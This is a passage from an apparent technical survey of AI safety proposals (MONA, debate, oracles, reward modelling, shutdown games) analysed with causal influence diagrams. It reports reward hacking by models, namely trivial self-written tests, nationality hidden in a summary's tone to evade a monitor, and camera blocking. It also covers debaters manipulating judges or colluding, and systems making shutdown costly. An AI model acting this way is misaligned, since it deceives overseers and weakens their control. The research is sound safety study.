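In these experiments, the system answers subquestions for new targets while it learns from earlier ones, so its current answers help build later targets. This creates the path current answer → later target → later score. The path gives the system an incentive to influence later targets only if training gives the current answer some credit for the later score. Supervised learning gives no such credit because it treats each recorded target as fixed.

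Suppose developers optimize a system for its total score over two rounds. Careful answers match the target 80% of the time in both rounds. Vague answers match 70% of the time in the first round, but they lead the person to write vague targets for the second, which the system matches every time. Careful answers then score 1.6 in total and vague answers 1.7, so the system would give vague answers. If developers optimized each round separately, it would give careful answers, because they score 0.8 in the first round and vague answers score 0.7.

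Developers can connect rounds like this without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. Such a system has an incentive to change its future data if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't find and use it, even with plenty of training. The paper looks for changes to the algorithm that would reveal a hidden incentive.

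In one test, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. Constant cooperation earns 0 points per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. Because the agents optimized only their present reward, they should have defected, and under ordinary training they almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. Each agent's own updates still favored defection, but habitual cooperators scored higher than habitual defectors, so the selection step kept copying them. A second test, in supervised learning, gave a similar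 result. Predicting one number badly made another number easier to predict at the next step, and learners exploited this when the researchers added selection.

Q-learning that valued only the present reward led to cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, even without a selection step. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it was often cooperating when it received the benefit of its earlier cooperation, and the algorithm credited the current move instead of the earlier one. Without a specially chosen starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

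Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners around several copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, but it was still as high as 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. The method failed in a simulated news recommender, where articles changed what users liked and which users stayed. There, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner and changed users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive.

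A causal influence diagram of a single learner, with its present reward as the only utility, would not have shown this result. The analyst also has to draw the selection step, which depends on rewards that earlier actions helped produce. The same could happen in iterated amplification if developers ran several versions for a few rounds and kept whichever matched its targets best.

### MONA: one step at a time, with a forecast

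An agent that considers only the next rating may be unable to carry out a task that takes many steps. *MONA* therefore rewards each action with an overseer's forecast of its value for the rest of the task. The agent maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the current state and action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast.

The paper compares causal influence diagrams for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary diagram counts the rewards at all later steps as utility, while the MONA diagram counts only the two rewards for the current step. The action still affects later states and rewards, but no path leads from them to utility. By the path test, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on anything after the current step. The diagram still allows an incentive to control the overseer's forecast, and the paper acknowledges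 that an agent could gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

The experiments test for multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps to work. In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same ratings, but the reward for passing the tests didn't reinforce the step in which it wrote them. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

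The second experiment has a model summarize a loan application and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor, because it described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its performance.

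In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which would mean the monitor didn't cause the concealment.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. Even when training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA replaced this with the intended behavior. If the overseer's forecasts were inaccurate, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task at all, which also made it more likely to block the camera.

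### What the forecast may depend on

These results hold only if the overseer judges whether an action looks useful without waiting to see its consequences. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate model that was no longer learning, and used the reward for that model's decision as the forecast. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Although the agent still optimized one step at a time, the diagram had regained a path through later events (summary → other model's decision → forecast).

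The safest forecast in the paper's ranking is the one about whether the action would help the overseer finish the task herself. This rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. The experiments mostly used a looser version, in which she predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the work. She could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice that a loan summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. If she waits for the real outcome and calculates the forecast from that, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

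MONA doesn't prevent an agent from deceiving the overseer with a single action. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply, and the coding agent can write a program that only hard-codes the answers needed to pass its tests. The paper argues that people can usually detect a trick in one step more easily than a plan spread over many. It recommends making each step small enough to evaluate accurately and combining MONA with methods that help people judge single steps. It is uncertain how small the steps would have to be for an agent with strongly superhuman abilities.

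The method also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid every longer plan. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to earn a high immediate reward, and then be in a position to take the second. The paper treats this as much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look bad to the overseer. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder but later recognized it as brilliant. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the forecast for each action is the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. It can reject an expert's mistake when another action has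 a higher value, whereas a perfect imitator repeats the mistake. In 2025, the developers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose misbehavior people can no longer reliably detect.

The published forecasts for the grid came from an exact calculation of the intended behavior, which wouldn't be available for most real tasks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced them with a learned overseer made of two models. One estimates the probability of intended behavior, the other estimates the probability of reward hacking, and the agent's reward is the difference. The first two rows below are Heath's summary of data released with the original paper, and the third is his best run with a learned overseer.

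| Agent in the camera grid | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. His agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that seldom completes the simple task may also be unable to carry out the more complicated hack, so the absence of hacks is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

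## Debate before a human judge

A person who rates a system's work may miss flaws in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding a second system that benefits from pointing them out. The two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The person judges which gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward.

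"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. A system called Alice answers Alaska, and another called Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. If Alice gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

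Developers would train the debaters by having a system play against itself. Once it is trained, they can ask for its opening answer and skip the debate.

A debate can settle a question that is far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which the judge can't count, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one of them is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, a very large class that covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long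 it takes. The proof assumes that the judge never errs in the final check. For human judges, they rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

### The diagram and the missing answer

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues include debate in their 2019 comparison as a way to reward answers that nobody can check in time. If a government asks how to keep the climate healthy for a century, developers can't wait 100 years to find out whether the advice was good. The diagram is a multi-agent CID:

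| Node | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Question | chance | nothing else in the diagram |
| Each statement | decision of one of the two systems | the question and the earlier statements, through information links |
| Judgment | chance | the statements |
| Each system's reward | utility | the judgment |

If $R^1$ and $R^2$ are the two rewards and a win is worth 1, then $R^2=1-R^1$.

We apply the path test from the first section to each debater in turn, holding the other's policy fixed and treating its statements as chance nodes. Each debater has the path statement → judgment → reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the judgment. Every path to reward passes through the judgment, so a debater can gain only by influencing it. The designers intend this incentive, since a debater without it would have no reason to argue. The graph also admits an incentive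 on the opponent's next statement, because a debater may gain by provoking a weak reply.

In debate, two agents with opposite interests each have a path from their statements through the human judge to their reward. A counterfactual oracle has no such path from its answer through its readers. Whether adding the second agent makes the outcome safe depends on how the judge responds to the statements. The graph alone doesn't show this, because it is the same for a judge who detects every lie and one who always picks the longer speech.

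The diagram also has no node for the true answer. The reward in debate depends only on the judge's decision, whereas in the oracle diagrams it depends on a state that the answer is supposed to match. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct. An analyst could add a node for the true answer, with information links to the debaters if they know it, but it would have no direct arrow to the rewards. The truth can affect the verdict only through what the judge already knows, or by making some statements easier to support than others. Irving and colleagues note that debate therefore needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, two systems can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

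### When truth is the better choice

A simple game shows what the judge has to do. Each debater chooses whether to argue for the truth or for a falsehood. When they choose differently, the one arguing for the truth wins with probability $p$. When they choose alike, each wins half the time. The table gives a debater's chance of winning:

| | Opponent argues for the truth | Opponent argues for a falsehood |
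|---|---|---|
| **Argue for the truth** | 1/2 | $p$ |
| **Argue for a falsehood** | $1-p$ | 1/2 |

Arguing for the truth changes a debater's chance of winning by $p-\tfrac12$, whatever the opponent does. Truth is therefore the dominant choice if $p$ is above one half, and falsehood is dominant if $p$ is below it.

A small difference between judges can thus have a large effect. If $p$ is 0.6, the judge picks the wrong side in 40% of debates between truth and falsehood, yet both debaters do best to tell the truth every time. If $p$ is 0.45, both do best to argue for falsehoods, and the judge never hears the right answer. In practice, the debaters have to learn which choice is better from wins and losses during training. If $p$ is 0.51, it would take about 10,000 debates to clearly distinguish truth's advantage from chance.

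An average $p$ above one half isn't enough if the debaters can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 for nine questions in ten and 0.3 for the tenth. The average is 0.66, but a debater that recognizes the hard questions does best to lie on them. $p$ also depends on the debaters. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent can't refute, which is one reason to have a system debate a copy of itself.

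### A judge with her own goal

So far we have modeled the judge as a chance node, which responds to the debaters' statements by a fixed rule. If we model her as an agent, the judgment becomes her decision and she needs a utility node. If her goal is to judge correctly, that node needs an arrow from the true answer, so we must add the true answer to the diagram.

The probability $p$ may now depend on what the judge expects from the debaters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gains 1 by choosing a correct answer and loses 0.1 by reading carefully. Truth beats falsehood 90% of the time when she reads carefully and 40% of the time when she skims. If both debaters always tell the truth, she will choose a correct answer either way, so she is better off skimming. But when she skims, the debaters are better off lying. Two honest debaters and a careful judge are therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

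Two lying debaters and a judge who skims are an equilibrium, because careful reading doesn't help her when both answers are false. The designers can prevent this by making her read a random share $q$ of debates carefully, without telling the debaters which ones. Truth is dominant if

$$0.9q+0.4(1-q)>0.5,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 20%. This takes the choice away from the judge, so a chance node describes her well again.

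Irving and colleagues warn that once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer need to, and one of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. They also consider a judge who prefers what she already believes. Such a judge could make falsehood the better choice on the questions where she starts out wrong.

### Collusion and later debates

Two debaters with opposed rewards have nothing to gain from an agreement, since whatever one wins the other loses. Irving and colleagues warn that if both were rewarded when both appear honest, they could agree on lies that sound consistent. A debater might also hack the computer that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. To represent this, the diagram would need the path statement → scoring software → both rewards. The opponent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but it would have less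 reason to do so if it expected the hack to reward it too.

When one network plays both sides, the analyst must decide how many agents to draw. A single agent that receives both rewards gets a total of 1 whatever happens, so it has no incentive to persuade the judge or to expose a lie. The rewards are opposed only if the training method credits each side's statements with that side's reward alone. Even then, two copies might cooperate if they shared a goal outside the debate, and the diagram would need another utility node to represent that goal.

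Verdicts can also affect later debates. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They argue that because the game is zero-sum, debaters that remember past debates have no reason to play differently. But debates are not independent if a statement changes how much the judge trusts the speaker afterward. Like the flattering assistant in the previous section, a debater might then accept a lower chance of winning now for a better chance later.

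A debater gains nothing from influence that helps both sides equally, such as steering the judge toward later questions that both sides find easier or making her more gullible toward everyone. Developers can remove the remaining incentive, to influence her in ways that favor one side, by hiding which debater is which or by training each debater on one verdict at a time, just as a single system can be trained on approval of one act at a time. The debaters may still affect the judge without this incentive. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who lead her to a correct verdict can still choose what else she learns along the way.

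### What counts as deceiving the judge

A debater that wins with a false answer may have deceived the judge, or it may have made an honest mistake. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a way to tell these apart. A structural causal game is a multi-agent CID together with the rules for how each variable depends on its parents. In such a game, one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

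1. The deceiver intends to bring about the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe the claim.

The definition identifies belief and intention by behavior, so applying it doesn't require looking inside a machine's mind. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if it chose its action to produce that effect, meaning it would have acted differently if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

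Suppose a debater argues that an unsafe bridge is safe and the judge rules in its favor, though she would have ruled the other way had she known the truth. The first condition holds in almost every debate, because a debater that tries to win intends the verdict. The second holds because her ruling was mistaken. The third depends on what the debater would have said in other circumstances. If it would have called the bridge safe whatever the facts were, it doesn't believe its own claim, and it has deceived her. If it relied on a faulty inspection report and would have said "unsafe" had it known better, it misled her by mistake. Ward and colleagues give the similar case of a tennis umpire who misjudges where a ball landed and sincerely makes the wrong call.

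This analysis applies only if the judge has a decision node, because the definition of belief doesn't cover chance nodes. It also overlooks false beliefs that don't affect the verdict. If the bridge is safe and the debater supports its case with an invented report, the judge might have ruled the same way without the report. In that case, the definition doesn't count her as believing the report is real, so the debater hasn't deceived her about it.

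*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, defines an incentive to deceive by comparing the game with one in which the target sees the hidden fact directly. In a debate, this means adding an information link from the true answer to the judge's decision. A debater has an incentive to deceive the judge if it gains by influencing her verdict only while she can't see the answer, and if her verdict differs from the one she would give if she saw it. In games with two agents, an agent that has a reason to signal something also has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy isn't truthful. The proof doesn't extend to games with three agents, and a debate has three, counting the judge. A debater's policy may be untruthful, but the judge can still reach the right verdict if the opponent exposes every lie.

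### Evidence from theory and a simple judge

Experimenters often tell one debater to argue for the true answer and the other for a false one. The share of verdicts for the true side is then an estimate of $p$.

Irving and colleagues ran an early test of debate with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, six in all. One argued for the correct digit and the other for whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend. The classifier could name the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time, but the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one wrong digit, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The programs could select misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, whereas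 debaters who use ordinary language can often make up evidence.

Theorists have tried to guarantee a high $p$ by changing the rules. In the original proof, the honest debater may need an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even if the liar has exponentially more. In one version, which Holland and colleagues restate, a debater gives a probability for each step of a long calculation, and its opponent may challenge any step. The judge checks only the challenged step, using repeated samples of human judgment or other outside evidence. A debater with a true claim can win at least two thirds of the time against any opponent, provided small errors in individual steps have only a limited effect on the result.

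In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes its purpose as reducing the risk from obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. Such theorems concern formal judges, so they apply to people only as far as people can judge the small steps reliably.

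### Evidence from people and language models

Experiments with language models gave mixed results in 2024. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could draw on a text that the judges hadn't seen. Kenton and colleagues found that, without such hidden material, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly.

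Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason by having weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and another, the critic, said whether it agreed. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and nobody replies. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

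Carro and colleagues also studied human judges, with 507 participants across all their experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after a conversation with a single system that argued for one answer. The improvement over people's earlier answers was statistically significant, but that doesn't by itself show that $p$ is above one half. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

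Language models benefited less reliably from the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a model to save time may therefore raise or lower $p$.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway a verdict when the facts stay the same. Each of 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing of the case to exploit a cognitive bias. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one language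 model, so manipulation in a typical debate might be weaker.

| Judge and setting | How often the judge chose the true side |
|---|---|
| Image classifier, six pixels, liar commits to one digit | 88.9% |
| Image classifier, four pixels, liar commits to one digit | 85.2% |
| People, claims about technology | 57.6% |
| People, detective stories, true side speaks first | 63% |
| People, detective stories, true side speaks second | 41% |

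The last two rows suggest that speaking order alone can move $p$ across one half. But the experiment used only four stories, and the true side spoke first in two and second in the other two, so some of the gap may come from differences between the stories. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did, or holding each debate twice, once in each order.

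Because style affects the judge, debaters also choose whether to manipulate. Suppose an honest debater beats a liar with probability $p = 0.55$ when both speak plainly, and manipulation adds 8.6 percentage points for a debater that uses it alone but cancels out when both do. A plain, honest debater then beats a manipulative liar only 46.4% of the time, while an honest debater that also manipulates wins 55% of the time. The best policy is to tell the truth manipulatively, so training could produce correct answers together with debaters skilled at exploiting people's biases.

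### Debate as a training method

Most of these experiments measure $p$ for debaters that were not trained against the judge. Training might lower $p$, because the debaters can discover the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as a fixed judge. In the comparison condition, the judge rated solutions written by a single system, Alice. Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate condition, a critic called Bob replied to each solution. The judge stayed about as good at recognizing correct answers, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly.

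Bob's role differs from that of a debater in the original proposal. If the judge gives Alice a share $r$ of its votes, Bob's reward is $1-r$, so he gains by attacking her solution even when it is right. Alice has a reason to be correct as long as correct solutions survive his critiques more often than wrong ones. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Since correct and wrong solutions both lost, Alice could learn little from her reward. Limiting each critique to 150 words fixed this, but it also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

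The causal influence diagram is the same with and without the word limit. The limit changes which statements the debaters can make and therefore how the judge responds.

People may need similar protection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite human debaters, including four world champions, try to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The experiment doesn't estimate $p$, because no opponent replied and the questions had no agreed answer. It concerns the arrow from a statement to a person's judgment,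 which both the honest and the lying side have in a debate.

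## The proposals side by side

The remaining diagram of the thirteen in the 2019 comparison shows comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's account of how advanced AI might develop. Drexler argues that the main safety concern comes from large collections of AI services, not from a single agent. One service might model the world, another make plans and a third choose between them. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Services use one another's outputs, and some develop and train other services. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give each service its own decision and utility nodes.

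A service with a short-term goal can still gain by influencing other services. Suppose customers want either 100 or 200 loaves of bread a day, with equal probability. One service forecasts sales, and another bakes that number of loaves. The forecaster earns a point when sales match its forecast. A forecast of 200 is right half the time, while a forecast of 100 is always right because the bakery then has only 100 loaves to sell. The forecaster therefore predicts 100, and customers often go without bread. The forecast affects the score through the path forecast → loaves baked → sales → score. Designers could remove this path by scoring the forecast against the number of loaves customers tried to buy.

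The path test works here because it applies to one service at a time. No node represents the goal of the whole collection, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the overall system doesn't fit naturally into an agent-centered view.

### One table for all the designs

The fourth column below lists people's reactions, their feedback and the reward function when they lie on a path from the system's action to its score. The last column gives the assumption that removes or prevents that path.

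| Proposal | What the score depends on | How human preferences reach the score | What lies between action and score | Assumption that removes the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | the state and the reward function at that time | designers write them into the reward function | the reward function | the agent can't change the reward function |
| Current-reward-function optimization | predicted states and the present reward function | through the present reward function | later reward functions, if the agent considers how they would change its actions | the agent plans as if its goal will stay the same |
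| Reward modeling | the state and the reward model | through feedback | feedback | people finish giving feedback before the agent acts, or their later feedback trains only its successors |
| Decoupled approval | a rating of an action drawn separately from the one taken | through ratings | ratings that the agent's action corrupts | none, but the effect averages out if tampering changes all ratings equally |
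| Counterfactual reward function | actual states and the feedback a safe policy would have produced | through the imagined feedback | actual feedback, but only as information for later actions | the agent's actions can't affect the imagined feedback |
| CIRL | the state and the human's true preferences | directly | the human's actions | none for her actions; fixed preferences keep the preferences themselves off the path |
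| Imitation | how well the answer matches a person's | through the person's own answer | nothing | she answers without seeing the system's answer |
| Approval of one act | the overseer's rating | through the rating | what she notices, expects and decides | none |
| MONA | immediate reward and the overseer's forecast | through the task reward and the forecast | the forecast | none |
| Iterated amplification | how well the answer matches a target | through the person who combines the weaker systems' answers | nothing within one round | training gives no credit for effects on later targets |
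| Oracle whose answers people read | the answer and the actual outcome | only through the choice of question | readers' reactions | the answer can't affect the outcome |
| Counterfactual oracle | the answer and the outcome if nobody reads it | only through the choice of question | nothing | nobody reads the answers that count, and the oracle can't tamper with the scoring |
| Debate | the judge's verdict | through the judge | the verdict | none |
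| Comprehensive AI services | each service's own measure of success | separately for each service | other services and their users, if they affect that measure | nothing a service causes can change its own measure |

In reward modeling, approval, MONA and debate, people judge what the system has done, so the system can gain by changing how they see its work. The designs with nothing in the fourth column either take human input from someone who hasn't seen the answer or use no human input in the score. This protects the score from manipulation, but it also prevents people from using the score to correct a particular answer.

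### Three replacements for what sets the score

The repairs for reward tampering that Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe all cut causal links. In most of them, the system can still influence the variable that used to set its score, but the designers now calculate the score from a replacement that the system can't influence. Counterfactual oracles do the same with the outcome that an answer has to match.

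Suppose a kitchen assistant plans a week of dinners and scores them by its owner's recorded preferences. She is recorded as eating meat, but she has just become a vegetarian. The assistant can simply ask her what she eats, or it can pester her until she says that anything will do. Pestering changes the record so that every dinner gets the maximum score.

Under current-reward-function optimization, the assistant judges its plans by the present record instead of the future one. This removes its incentive to pester her, but also its incentive to ask her, so it plans meat dinners until she corrects the record herself. If she does so on Wednesday, it throws away the meat it bought on Monday. The design therefore gives the assistant no reason to learn and can make its behavior inconsistent over time.

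Inconsistency can also arise when designers base reward on the agent's beliefs, as in the repair for the camera with pictures taped over its lens. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state of the world over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on these numbers would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. The agent can avoid this by judging its future with its present model, but it may then have an incentive to protect that model from further training.

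CIRL replaces the record with what the owner really wants, which the assistant can't see. The assistant now has a reason to ask her, but it has to infer her wishes from her answer. If it takes a polite "whatever you like" literally, it may keep planning meat. It can't discover the mistake from its true score because it never sees that score.

A counterfactual design uses what she would have said if the assistant had asked one plain question on Monday and done nothing else. Pestering her can't change that answer, but the assistant has to estimate what she would have said in a conversation that never took place. If she tries a lentil dish on Wednesday and hates it, her complaint may not count, because she wouldn't have made it in answer to Monday's question. Counterfactual oracles must also estimate a world that usually doesn't occur, so their developers sometimes hide an answer to make it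 occur.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues group counterfactual reward functions with CIRL because both rely on something the agent can't influence and doesn't observe. But the two pose different inference problems. The designers of a CIRL agent have to specify how preferences produce behavior, whereas an agent can learn to predict counterfactual feedback if people respond by the same stable rules in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

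One design in their paper leaves the path in place but uses a reward function that takes the full history of actions and observations as input. Such a function could detect that the agent had taped a picture to its lens and withhold the reward. A function that does this exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, because it could reward exactly that behavior. But a designer who knew the behavior in such detail could usually program it directly.

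### Why debate doesn't fit the pattern

None of these replacements works for debate. Scoring the debaters by the opinion the judge held beforehand would remove their incentive to mislead her, but also their incentive to inform her. Scoring them by the verdict she would give if nobody spoke has the same problem, because that verdict is just her earlier opinion. Scoring them against the true answer would work if someone could check it in time, but debate is intended for questions where nobody can.

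Debate has to keep the path through the judge. Its safeguard is an opponent that uses the same path, so the outcome depends on how the judge responds to both sides. Approval and MONA also keep a path through human judgment, but their safeguard is to count only one action at a time.

### Shutdown games

In 2023, Carey and Everitt made a second comparison, which sets several algorithms the same problem. Carey's thesis calls the diagrams for this problem shutdown games. An AI system makes two decisions, with a human's request in between:

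first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The human is a chance node, so she may be irrational or inattentive. A policy is beneficial if it gives her a utility of at least 0, the neutral level, on average. Shutdown also requires any other systems the AI has created to stop.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose more conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the rest, while ending the conversation is worth 0. If the bot lets users decide for themselves and stops when they ask, they gain ½ on average.

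Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is beneficial if it meets three conditions. Here, $H=0$ is a request to shut down, $S=0$ is shutdown, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the human would get if the system shut down.

- Obedience means that the system always shuts down on request, or $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$. The "do" means that we set the request by hand, so the condition includes requests she wouldn't normally make.
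- Vigilance means that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off if the system stopped. She may also request it when she doesn't need to.
- Caution means that shutting down would leave her at or above the neutral level on average, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$.

The proof is that a vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever stopping is better for her, and an obedient system does so. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the system always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral for her.

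Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's power supply, so that continuing has a utility of −5 and stopping has a utility of −10. A vigilant human lets it run because stopping it would be worse. An obedient system would have stopped if she had asked, but she is still worse off than neutral.

A system can also benefit people without following their instructions. Suppose the chatbot manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they need, then does the opposite of what they request. Users still gain ½ on average, but the chatbot fails every time for a user who comes to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt show that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a test of human control. Under this test, running the system must remain at least as good as shutting it down after any change in the human's values and behavior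 that leaves her vigilant.

The three conditions allow some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the benefit outweighed the harm.

Carey and Everitt then examine four algorithms. Utility indifference compensates the system for being told to shut down, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the shutdown request. At its first decision, the system plans as if no request will come, so it may create helpers that nobody can switch off. Causal indifference makes the system plan for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one the human gives, so it has a reason to stay able to obey. CIRL maximizes the human's utility directly. Constrained optimization pursues any chosen goal but considers only policies that meet all three conditions.

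| Algorithm | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | only for requests that actually occur, if the first decision leaves the system able to stop | only by assumption | only by assumption |
| Causal indifference | yes, if obedience is possible and the penalty for disobeying is large enough | only by assumption | only by assumption |
| CIRL | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
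| Constrained optimization | required | required | required |

The indifference methods remove the system's reason to influence the shutdown request, but the system may still influence it as a side effect. In one counterexample, manipulating the human earns the system extra reward even when her request stays the same. Under both methods, the system manipulates her, and she may then fail to request a shutdown she needs. It follows her instructions, but her average utility is −¼.

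CIRL can get the system to shut down whenever the human needs it to if the system learns her values before its second decision, knows what she has observed and can reliably shut itself down, and if she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Even then, the system may ignore her if it misunderstands how her behavior reflects her preferences.

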